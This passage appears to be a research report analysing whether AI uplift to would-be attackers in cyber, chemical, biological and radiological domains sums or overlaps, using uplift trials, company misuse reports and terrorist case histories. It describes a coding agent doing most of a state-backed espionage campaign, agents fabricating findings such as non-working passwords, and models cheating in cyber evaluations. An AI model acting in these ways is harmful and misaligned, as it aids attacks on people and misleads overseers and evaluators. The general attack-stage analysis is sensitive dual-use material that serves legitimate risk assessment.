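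There seems to be no public count of people who belong to both a hacking group and a group that seeks mass casualties. Even a good count could mislead, because the two pools probably differ so much in size that the same overlap would be a tiny share of one and a large share of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 cyber criminals and 20 people who want to carry out a biological attack, and that five people are in both pools. Those five are 0.05 per cent of the cyber criminals but 25 per cent of the would-be biological attackers.

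How much the sum overstates the total depends on the uplift that the five people in both pools get in each domain. For each person, the sum is too high by the smaller of the two uplifts. If these people's cyber attacks would do little harm compared with a biological attack, adding the cyber estimate to the biological one hardly overstates the total, even though they make up a quarter of the biological pool.

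### Recorded misuse of AI assistants

The databases of past plots mostly cover people who had no AI assistant, while AI companies' misuse reports cover people who did. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists seven areas of harm: hacking, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and distillation, which here means using a model's outputs to train another model without permission.

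One company's assistants had therefore attracted misuse in at least three of the four domains within nine months. This confirms that a general assistant attracts people with very different aims, but not that any one person had several of them. In the cyber cases, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) identifies suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. The first two have the weakest reasons to take up chemical or biological weapons. Politically motivated individuals are the most plausible link between cyber attacks and the other domains, since someone with a political grievance might consider sabotage or a bomb as well as an intrusion.

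Money was also prominent in the company's earlier cases. The fraud section of its August report (Anthropic, 2025) includes a shop for stolen payment cards, a bot for romance scams and a service that created false identities. A great many people could run such businesses without increasing the number who want to commit mass murder.

According to CyberScoop's summary, the 2026 report found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. This widens what a person can do within one domain. If assistants do the same across domains, so that a hacker could manage a chemical project, more people would be able to carry out attacks in several domains. But a criminal who only wants money would still have no reason to attempt a chemical project.

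These records are a poor basis for measuring overlap. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that its cases are the most notable examples rather than typical misuse, so their proportions can't represent misuse in general. The records also leave out people Anthropic failed to detect and people who used another developer's model or ran a downloadable one on their own computer. A careful attacker has good reason to evade detection or use one of those other models.

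The cases also may not show everything each person would have attempted, because Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web. Someone banned for a cyber attack might have asked about explosives a month later, but the record would show only the first interest. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which include its most capable, so the cases are mostly evidence about what people attempted with weaker assistants.

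Companies could produce better evidence from data they already hold. The most useful figure would be the share of accounts flagged in one domain that had also made serious requests in another. The 2026 report sorts cases by area of harm, which can't show this share. The figure would still need careful interpretation, because a student, a novelist or a safety tester might ask alarming questions in several fields without intending harm.

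### Overlap between each pair of domains

The table gives a rough judgement for each pair. "High" means that at least a third of the people in the smaller pool would probably also consider the other method.

| Pair of domains | Likely overlap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High as a share of biological attackers (39–57%), lower as a share of chemical attackers (11–33%) | START's counts of events and individuals |
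| Chemical and engineering | High for bombs, low for radiological and nuclear weapons except in a few ambitious groups | Abandoned plots; Aum and al-Qaida |
| Biological and engineering | Probably high for bombs among people interested in toxins, unknown for people who want to start an epidemic | Abandoned plots, including the British ricin case |
| Cyber and chemical | Low as a share of cyber attackers, unknown as a share of chemical attackers | Differences in motive |
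| Cyber and biological | Low as a share of cyber attackers, unknown as a share of biological attackers | Differences in motive |
| Cyber and engineering | Unknown | Politically motivated hackers might consider either |

The cyber and engineering categories also overlap. An attack that damages a power station through its computers could count as either. If the teams estimating each risk both include it, they count the same attack twice, regardless of how many hackers would also build a bomb.

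START's figures can be used to estimate how much adding the biological and chemical risks could overstate their total. If each event represents one attacker who will use the more harmful of the methods available, adding the two domains gives 588 attackers, 132 biological and 456 chemical, but counts 51 of them twice. If these 51 are no more dangerous than the rest, the overstatement is largest when the two methods are equally harmful, at 51/588, or about 9 per cent of the sum. The same calculation with START's individuals gives 18 to 21 per cent. Either error is small compared with the uncertainty in Righetti's estimate for a single domain.

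The error would be larger if versatile attackers were also the most capable. If each of the 51 did ten times as much harm as each of the others, with either method, the sum would exceed the total by about a third. Aum's record supports this possibility, since it had the money and staff for several programmes and caused more casualties than most. But Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access, who may have no particular interest in chemicals. The overlap among the few attackers capable of a catastrophe could therefore be much higher or much lower than in START's figures, and there are too few of them to tell.

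## Steps that every kind of attack shares

Attackers who would never consider each other's methods may still face the same obstacles. For example, people planning chemical and radiological attacks both have to pay for equipment and avoid the police. An assistant that helps with these steps raises the risk in both domains, even if no attacker would switch between them. The total risk may also be smaller than the sum of the risks in each domain, depending on whether a step requires knowledge or something that each attempt uses up.

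### The stages of an attack

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into stages. The chemical and biological lists are identical, running from choosing a weapon and a target, through acquiring resources and production, to delivery and getting past defences. The radiological list leaves out one stage. The nuclear list, which is about smuggling material rather than building a bomb, replaces production with transport and a border crossing.

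The study's choice of experts also shows that the domains have more in common on the practical side of an attack than on the technical side. Specialists in terrorism and organised crime could generally judge the practical side of plans in several domains. Each domain needed its own technical experts, although the radiological and nuclear ones largely overlapped.

Cyber attacks skip some of these stages, as this rough comparison shows.

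| Stage | Biological, chemical and most engineering attacks | Cyber attacks | Does an attempt use it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Needed | Needed | The time, but not the knowledge |
| Money | Needed | Needed, often in small amounts | Yes |
| Materials | Needed, and often controlled | Skipped, apart from ordinary computers and online services | Mostly, though some equipment can serve again |
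| Hands-on skill | Needed in a laboratory or workshop | Skipped | No, though practice takes time |
| Secrecy | Hiding purchases, work and travel | Hiding an identity and activity online | Not the knowledge, but an arrest ends every plan |
| Delivery | Usually requires someone to reach the target | Happens over a network | Usually, though an attacker can reuse software |

Planning and secrecy are the main stages common to all four domains. Cyber attacks skip the physical stages, where written advice helps least.

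### What an attempt uses up

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. An attacker's money and time are rival, because what goes into a chemical plot is not available for a bomb. Willing helpers are also rival. A dozen or so trusted people were behind all of Aum Shinrikyo's attacks.

Knowledge is not used up when someone applies or shares it. Someone who has learned to plan a complicated project can use that skill again, and an assistant that explains it to one attacker can explain it to a thousand more. If attackers in several domains lack the same knowledge, that shared gap causes the risks in those domains to rise and fall together, but it does not make them overlap.

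In an invented example, ten people are willing to attack in either of two domains, but each has time for only one attempt. An attempt in either domain succeeds 2 per cent of the time without the assistant and 6 per cent with it, because the assistant supplies the same missing knowledge in both. Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is 0.2. If the assistant helps in only one domain and all ten people choose it, the expected number rises to 0.6, an increase of 0.4. Adding the separate estimates for the two domains gives an increase of 0.8. But if the assistant helps in both, the expected number is still 0.6, so the combined increase is 0.4, half the sum.

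Now suppose that each person has time for an attempt in both domains. The expected number of successes is 0.4 without the assistant and 1.2 with help in both domains. The one-at-a-time estimates are still 0.4 each, but help in both domains now adds 0.8, which equals their sum. The people and the knowledge they lacked are the same in both cases, and only the amount of time differs.

When four domains share a bottleneck, an analyst has to ask what kind it is. If attackers in all four need the same few helpers, that is a reason to expect the total risk to be less than the sum of the risks in each domain, but a shared need to know how to avoid detection gives no reason to expect this.

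Some stages involve both rival and non-rival bottlenecks. Laboratory skill is a form of knowledge, but gaining it takes months that an attacker could have spent on something else. An attacker can reuse knowledge of how to stay hidden, but an arrest over one plot prevents the next. An assistant can also ease a rival bottleneck indirectly, by doing work that would otherwise take up the attacker's time.

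### How a shared step multiplies

A simple model divides an attack into one shared step and one step specific to the domain:

chance of success = chance of passing the shared step × chance of passing the domain-specific step

In the invented figures below, attackers pass the shared step 10 per cent of the time. Those who pass it then pass the specific step 2 per cent of the time in the first domain and 20 per cent in the second.

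| What the assistant improves | Success in first domain | Success in second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 2% |
| Shared step, from 10% to 30% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Specific steps, doubled in both domains | 0.4% | 4% |
| Both | 1.2% | 12% |

Tripling the chance of completing the shared step triples the risk in every domain that depends on it. Improvements at successive steps multiply, so tripling the chance of success at one step and doubling it at the other makes an attack six times as likely to succeed. If the chance of completing the shared step stays at 10 per cent, an attack's overall chance of success cannot exceed 10 per cent, even if the assistant makes the domain-specific step certain to succeed.

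Adding the separate gains from the two improvements understates their combined effect. Improving only the shared step adds 0.4 and 4 percentage points, and improving only the specific steps adds 0.2 and 2. These gains sum to 6.6 points, but making both improvements adds 1 and 10 points, or 11 in total.

This excess comes from combining steps within a domain, not from combining domains. If each team counts all the help the assistant gives attackers in its domain, including help with the shared step, the teams will report 1 and 10 points. Those figures can be added if the attackers are different people or have the resources for both attempts. The danger is that each team tests only its own science and nobody tests planning or secrecy. The teams would then report 0.2 and 2 points, a fifth of the true figures.

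In Righetti's model of engineered epidemics, gains at different steps multiply. Among science graduates, a hypothetical AI raises laboratory ability elevenfold and willingness twofold, making attacks 22 times as likely. The overall risk rises only about sevenfold, because the AI makes less difference to people with doctorates. The model's central estimates for getting past practical obstacles, such as the police, are the same with and without AI. If an assistant made that step easier too, the gain would multiply the others.

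### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of AI help with hands-on work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without technical instruction from staff on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

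Three of the tasks were the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

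The trial gives good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but can't rule out a useful one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, so it did not test whether AI helps people buy supplies or set up a laboratory unnoticed, which are two of the stages that biological attacks share with chemical ones.

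Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances at each one. But the trial's results show that multiplying average rates can mislead. People could attempt to produce a virus only after they had succeeded at growing cells, so the 12 per cent of the internet group who produced one had passed both tasks. Since 18 per cent of the group assembled DNA, multiplying the two rates predicts that about 2 per cent would finish all three tasks, but 6.6 per cent did. For the group with AI, the prediction is about 3 per cent and the result was 5.2 per cent.

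Nine people finished, while multiplying the average success rates predicts about four. These numbers are small, but the likely explanation is that the same able people tended to succeed at every task. A model that multiplies averages will underestimate such people's chance of finishing. The share of people who finish an attack still can't exceed the share who pass its hardest step.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

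*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges the obvious reading of the trial, that AI can explain laboratory work but can't supply manual skill. It reanalyzes participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA task. That task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which needed no manual skill.

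Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, according to their notebooks. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did. The bench work had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, and only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong.

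If all 60 had started with the right choices and done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, part of what looked like poor manual skill was a lack of good advice, which a better model can give to any number of people. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that older models handled poorly written questions much less well.

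Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports this argument for growing cells, which more than half of the novices managed without AI. It gives less support for the harder tasks, which more than four in five failed even with AI.

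The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has drawn a more worrying conclusion from its own studies. According to the government's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. But AISI withheld most of its results on how people perform in the laboratory, so the claim is hard to compare with the Active Site trial. For models from mid-2025, the Active Site trial is the better evidence because its results are published.

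A large gain in laboratory skill would raise the overall risk by a smaller factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. In the shared-step model, a fivefold gain at one step makes attacks by the people who need that help five times as likely. The forecast would fit that model if those people accounted for a quarter of the original risk, because that quarter would grow to one and a quarter while the other three-quarters stayed the same, doubling the total. The other three-quarters might come from trained scientists or laboratory accidents.

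### Planning and analysis

Assistants have made a larger difference in tests that people can complete at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to ten people without a science background and 47 people with technical training but little experience of complex biology. Some used only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of problems, people with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison.

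The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did. The novices were evidently not getting as much from the models as they could have, so practice alone might increase the uplift.

AISI measured a task closer to planning, which was writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but that treats odds as if they were probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54 per cent, which is less than three times as high.

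Those tests cover only biology. Gupta and colleagues compared four domains in a study of 527 non-experts and an unreleased model. One group wrote a plan using ordinary internet search and then revised it with the model's help. A second group had only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. The scenarios called for at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, for obtaining and moving nuclear material. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

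The model gave "material uplift", as the study defines it, only for radiological plans, and uplift was smallest in biology. To meet that definition, the model had to help both people starting from scratch and people revising a plan on at least one measure of quality, each by at least a tenth of the scale and by more than chance would explain. A domain could therefore fail the test and still have some real uplift. After the radiological result, Amazon added training and filters, and the model no longer met the threshold in a further test.

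The weak result for biology seems to conflict with the large gains that Zhang's group and AISI found. Differences in models and participants could explain part of the gap. The studies also measured different things. Answering a virology question is one part of one stage, while a plan has to cover everything from buying supplies to getting past defences. A big improvement in one part may therefore barely change an expert's view of the whole plan.

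Gupta and colleagues also scored the plans' scientific quality separately from practical matters such as evading the police. If the model had been good at the stages that all attacks share, practical scores should have risen in every domain. The clearest sign of a practical gain was among people revising chemical plans, and the scientific quality of those plans did not improve. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that one assistant had made the shared stages easier across domains. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

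*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, draws on both kinds of biology trial and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert at several tasks that connect digital and physical work, including designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Such advances could reduce the physical work an attack requires.

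No published laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have used models from 2026. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For Beam, the company ran a small planning study that gave novices five hours with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The study was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and it compared the two models with each other rather than with the internet alone. The 2025 laboratory results are therefore best read as a lower bound on what current models can do for a novice.

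### Cyber attacks without a human bottleneck

No public trial seems to have given some would-be hackers an assistant and others only the internet. The main evidence comes from tests of models working alone. These are more informative about cyber attacks than similar tests would be about biology, because a model that can break into a network may need only an instruction, while even a perfect laboratory protocol written by a model still needs somebody to follow it.

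In AISI's tests, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which would typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

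GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

These figures need some caution because AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow and found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make scores misleading. Simulations also leave out much of what a criminal has to do, such as collecting a ransom without being traced. But the physical stages that held back novices in the laboratory don't limit cyber attacks. Recent assistants have therefore probably made a larger share of the steps easier in cyber attacks than in biological or chemical ones.

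### Whether a model's skills rise together

If one general ability underlies a model's skill in every domain, a new model is likely to be more dangerous in all of them at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains (METR, 2026). It gives this as one reason to think the laboratory trial has lessons for other threats.

AISI's results are consistent with this. Models first beat its biology experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and their chemistry scores have since been catching up with their biology scores. Over the same period, models progressed from apprentice-level to expert-level cyber tasks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes one way skill can carry over between domains. General coding agents can increasingly run biological design software that used to require a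 specialist, so a model that gets better at programming can also get better at biology.

But correlated scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Any two skills that improve over time will be correlated across a series of models, even if progress in one does nothing for the other. A better test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those that are unusually good at biology are also unusually good at cyber. Old tests can also make the scores harder to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones.

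Skills can also rise together without reaching the same level. In the Amazon study, experts judged the model's instructions at least as good as an expert's for 69 per cent of the chemical plans and 68 per cent of the radiological ones, but only 26 per cent of the nuclear plans and 19 per cent of the biological ones. Good instructions did not guarantee better plans either, since chemistry had the highest share of instructions rated this well, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own evaluation.

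The dates on which companies declared their models highly capable point to a similar pattern. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly, as Zhang and colleagues note, because its trials had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. That gap of about seven months is short compared with the years of progress before it, but long enough for a model to count as dangerous in one domain and not yet in another. The dates are only a rough guide to skill, because they also depend on where each company set its thresholds and how cautious it was.

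Uneven progress affects which methods attackers choose as well as how much harm they can do. If an assistant made every method three times as likely to succeed, the most promising method would stay the same, and people already set on an attack would have little new reason to switch. If it helped mainly with cyber attacks, or mainly with radiological ones, it would change the ranking of methods. Attackers able and willing to use several methods might then move towards the domain where the assistant helped most.

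## How the total can reach or exceed the sum

A limited pool of attackers keeps the total below the sum only if each attacker makes one attempt, the pool stays the same size, and no attack makes another worse. Attackers who try again after a failure can bring the total closer to the sum, but repeated attempts alone cannot raise it above the sum. The total can exceed the sum if AI does much of the attackers' work, if the assistant attracts people who would not have been tempted by help in only one domain, or if one attack weakens the response to another.

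### Trying again after a failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has no chance of success without the assistant. With its help, a biological attempt succeeds 3 per cent of the time, a chemical attempt 2 per cent and a cyber attempt 1 per cent. An attacker who can make only one attempt has at best a 3 per cent chance. If the attacker tries all three methods, moving on after each failure, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 94.1 per cent. The chance of success is then 5.9 per cent, almost the sum of 6 per cent.

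That calculation gives a failed attacker another turn every time. If q is the chance of carrying on after a failure, then

chance of success = 0.03 + (q × 0.97 × 0.02) + (q² × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.01)

| Chance of carrying on after each failure | Chance of eventual success | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 52% |
| 37.5% | 3.9% | 64% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 83% |
| 100% | 5.9% | 98% |

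Arrest usually ends the sequence of attempts. Renard (2020), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, reviewed the court files of 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium since 1990 and found that fewer than 5 per cent returned to terrorist activity. In England and Wales, courts convicted only six of 196 released terrorist offenders of another terrorist offence between 2013 and 2019. At rates like these, repeated attempts barely raise the total.

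Two other studies found that about 60 per cent of people reoffended. One, from Israel, counted anyone who returned to prison, possibly including people whose offences had nothing to do with terrorism. The other used terrorists' memoirs, which leaders are more likely to write than people with short careers. Renard reasonably rejects both as guides to terrorists in general. But the people who start weapons programmes are often leaders too. Egypt jailed Ayman al-Zawahiri in 1981, and in 1999 he helped start al-Qaida's biological programme. A later Combating Terrorism Center article collects European cases of convicted terrorists who went on to plan or carry out attacks, and quotes Renard's warning that even a few could pose a serious threat.

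Someone whose work fails without attracting the police is much freer to carry on. In Binder's data, at least 37.5 per cent of abandoned plots led to a conventional plot, and the table uses this minimum. Organisations can be even more persistent, as Aum Shinrikyo was when it moved from biological weapons to sarin.

Al-Qaida also continued after a failure, but it kept pursuing the same weapon, anthrax. *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) traces the work to May 1999, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000 and turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian science graduate who also took part in an operation to bomb Indonesian churches in December 2000. The invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory.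 Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

The Deccan Herald reported instead that al-Zawahiri had the two scientists work separately and that al-Qaida acquired both a laboratory and deadly strains. Pita and Gunaratna's account is more detailed and draws on interviews with intelligence officers involved in the arrests. If they are right, the attempts came one after the other and ended only with a war and an arrest.

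Repeated attempts with one weapon raise the one-at-a-time estimates as well as the total. Suppose the attacker in the first example could make three independent attempts with any mixture of methods. Three biological attempts would give an 8.7 per cent chance of success, three chemical ones 5.9 per cent and three cyber ones 3 per cent, which sum to 17.6 per cent. With help in every domain, the attacker would do best to make all three attempts biological, so the total would be 8.7 per cent, about half the sum, as it was with one attempt.

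Repeated attempts therefore close the gap only when retrying the same method is pointless. That could happen if the first failure revealed a lasting obstacle, such as a material the attacker can't get. But some lasting obstacles would also hinder the attacker in the next domain. A careless person, or a group with an erratic leader, is likely to do badly with every method, and the chance of success across all three would then be lower than 5.9 per cent.

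### AI agents as attackers' labour

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps instead of only advising a person. If agents do most of the work, each attempt takes less of an attacker's time, so one person could pursue several at once.

The total can exceed the sum when the assistant saves attackers time. In an invented example, 100 attackers each have one year and can use either of two methods. Without the assistant, an attempt takes the whole year and succeeds 3 per cent of the time. With its help, an attempt takes six months and succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Trying the same method twice doesn't improve an attacker's chances.

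Without the assistant, the attackers average three successes. If it helps in only one domain, they average four, because the six months left over are too short for an unaided attempt in the other domain. Each one-at-a-time estimate is therefore one additional success, and the sum is two. If the assistant helps in both domains, every attacker has time for two attempts and the average rises to eight. The total is then five additional successes, two and a half times the sum.

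The result changes if attackers can usefully repeat a method. Help in one domain alone would then produce eight successes, so each estimate would be 5 and the sum would be 10. The total would still be 5, half the sum. Faster work makes the attackers more dangerous in both versions, but whether it makes the risks super-additive depends on what they could have done with the spare time.

The best-documented case of agents supplying this kind of labour is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and pursued several targets in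 parallel. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Even at ten minutes of review for each hour of the agent's work, one person could supervise six such operations at once.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Checking uses up some of the time the agent saves, although later models may need less checking.

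Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now stand out by their orchestration (how well they combine models and tools into a larger operation) rather than their technical skill. The cases in its September 2026 misuse report include what CyberScoop describes as an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates. An exploit is software or a technique that takes advantage of a security weakness. A small team without state backing can evidently organise this kind of work.

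Agents also need less supervision as they become able to complete longer tasks. METR tracks this in much the same way as AISI, using an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

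An attacker may care as much about how many copies of an agent can run at once as about the agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Looking for weaknesses in thirty unrelated networks can be divided in the same way, so it doesn't require a long time horizon.

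But more copies won't overcome every obstacle. METR ran an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, several times on each of a set of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. More runs would not help with the tasks it always fails, just as repeated attempts don't help an attacker who faces a lasting obstacle.

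Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts about automated research, but a weaker one for misuse, because an employer needs an agent that usually succeeds and an attacker may not. Someone attacking thirty networks may be satisfied with three successes, as long as the failures don't lead to an arrest.

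Biological and chemical attacks require physical work. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with and without AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to put into words. Pita and Gunaratna argue that producing anthrax takes a team with several kinds of expertise, and that small independent cells are much less likely to assemble one. AI agents could supply some of the team's knowledge and do its paperwork, but people would still have to buy the materials and do the laboratory work.

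The more physical projects an attacker runs, the harder it is to keep them secret. Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of alerting the police before the attack, and discovering one ends them all. A single project stays hidden 80 per cent of the time, but three together stay hidden only about 51 per cent of the time. If hidden projects succeed 3, 2 and 1 per cent of the time, as in the first example, 100 attackers who each pursue only the best one average 2.4 successes. Estimating each project on its own and adding the results gives 4.8. Attackers who run all three in parallel average 3.1, so the extra labour closes less than a third of the gap between 2.4 and 4.8.

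A hacker in a country that won't extradite suspects has less to fear from a failed attempt, so for now AI agents are most likely to increase the number of attempted cyberattacks, which mainly raises the cyber estimate. They would do more to raise the total relative to the sum if they made it easy for people planning a physical attack to add a cyberattack.

### Whether new means create new intent

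A capable assistant might also make more people want to attempt mass harm. The best-known evidence that talk about a weapon can attract attackers is a message al-Zawahiri sent to al-Qaida's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. A journalist later found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaida had noticed chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make.

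Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its people. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaida's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The two accounts are compatible if the attack made al-Qaida interested in unconventional weapons generally and the warnings then led it to focus on biological weapons.

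Neither account shows that warnings or examples turned peaceful people into attackers. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, the year before the message, and the organisation already had a committee for such weapons. Al-Qaida's leaders wanted to kill large numbers of people before they read the book al-Zawahiri was recommending. Only the weapon they considered changed, which is substitution. A biology team that counted al-Qaida as a new biological threat in 1999 would have been right, but the number of groups seeking mass casualties would have been the same.

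The message is stronger evidence that attackers respond to how easy a weapon seems. Al-Zawahiri started a programme partly because he thought the weapons were simple to make, and more than two years later it had not produced one. A public warning that an AI assistant makes some weapon easy could also lead attackers to try making it, even if the warning exaggerated how much the assistant helps. Anthropic has said that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Such warnings help governments and companies prepare, but would-be attackers can also read them.

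Successful ransom hijackings drew imitators, which suggests that successful attacks may enlarge the pool of attackers more than warnings do. If Tenet's account of al-Qaida is right, imitation can also cross from one type of weapon to another, since Aum used a chemical agent and al-Qaida later pursued anthrax.

A larger pool of potential attackers doesn't automatically make the total risk exceed the sum of the risks in each domain, because a careful separate estimate for each domain already includes the newcomers who would be attracted by the assistant's help there.

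The total can exceed the sum only if the assistant's breadth attracts people who would not be attracted by help in any one domain. Suppose 100 people would begin only if they had at least a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. In the first example, no single method gives them that chance, so each one-at-a-time estimate is zero. With help in every domain, they could work through all three methods and have a 5.9 per cent chance, so all 100 would begin and about six would succeed.

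Few people can calculate their chances so precisely, and many attackers are too attached to one method to be swayed by having three to choose from. The example best fits someone who wants to kill a great many people, doesn't care how, and has not acted because every method looked hopeless.

People like that are rare, and better means may not produce many more of them. Foreign fighters who return from jihadist wars are a useful test, since they have training and have already joined a violent movement. Few have intended to use that training at home. According to Renard, the share who became involved in terrorist plots after returning has been well below 10 per cent since the 1980s, and possibly below 1 per cent. Among 134 returned fighters who became involved in plots, most attacked or were arrested within five months of returning. Renard takes this as a sign that many had come home intending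 to attack.

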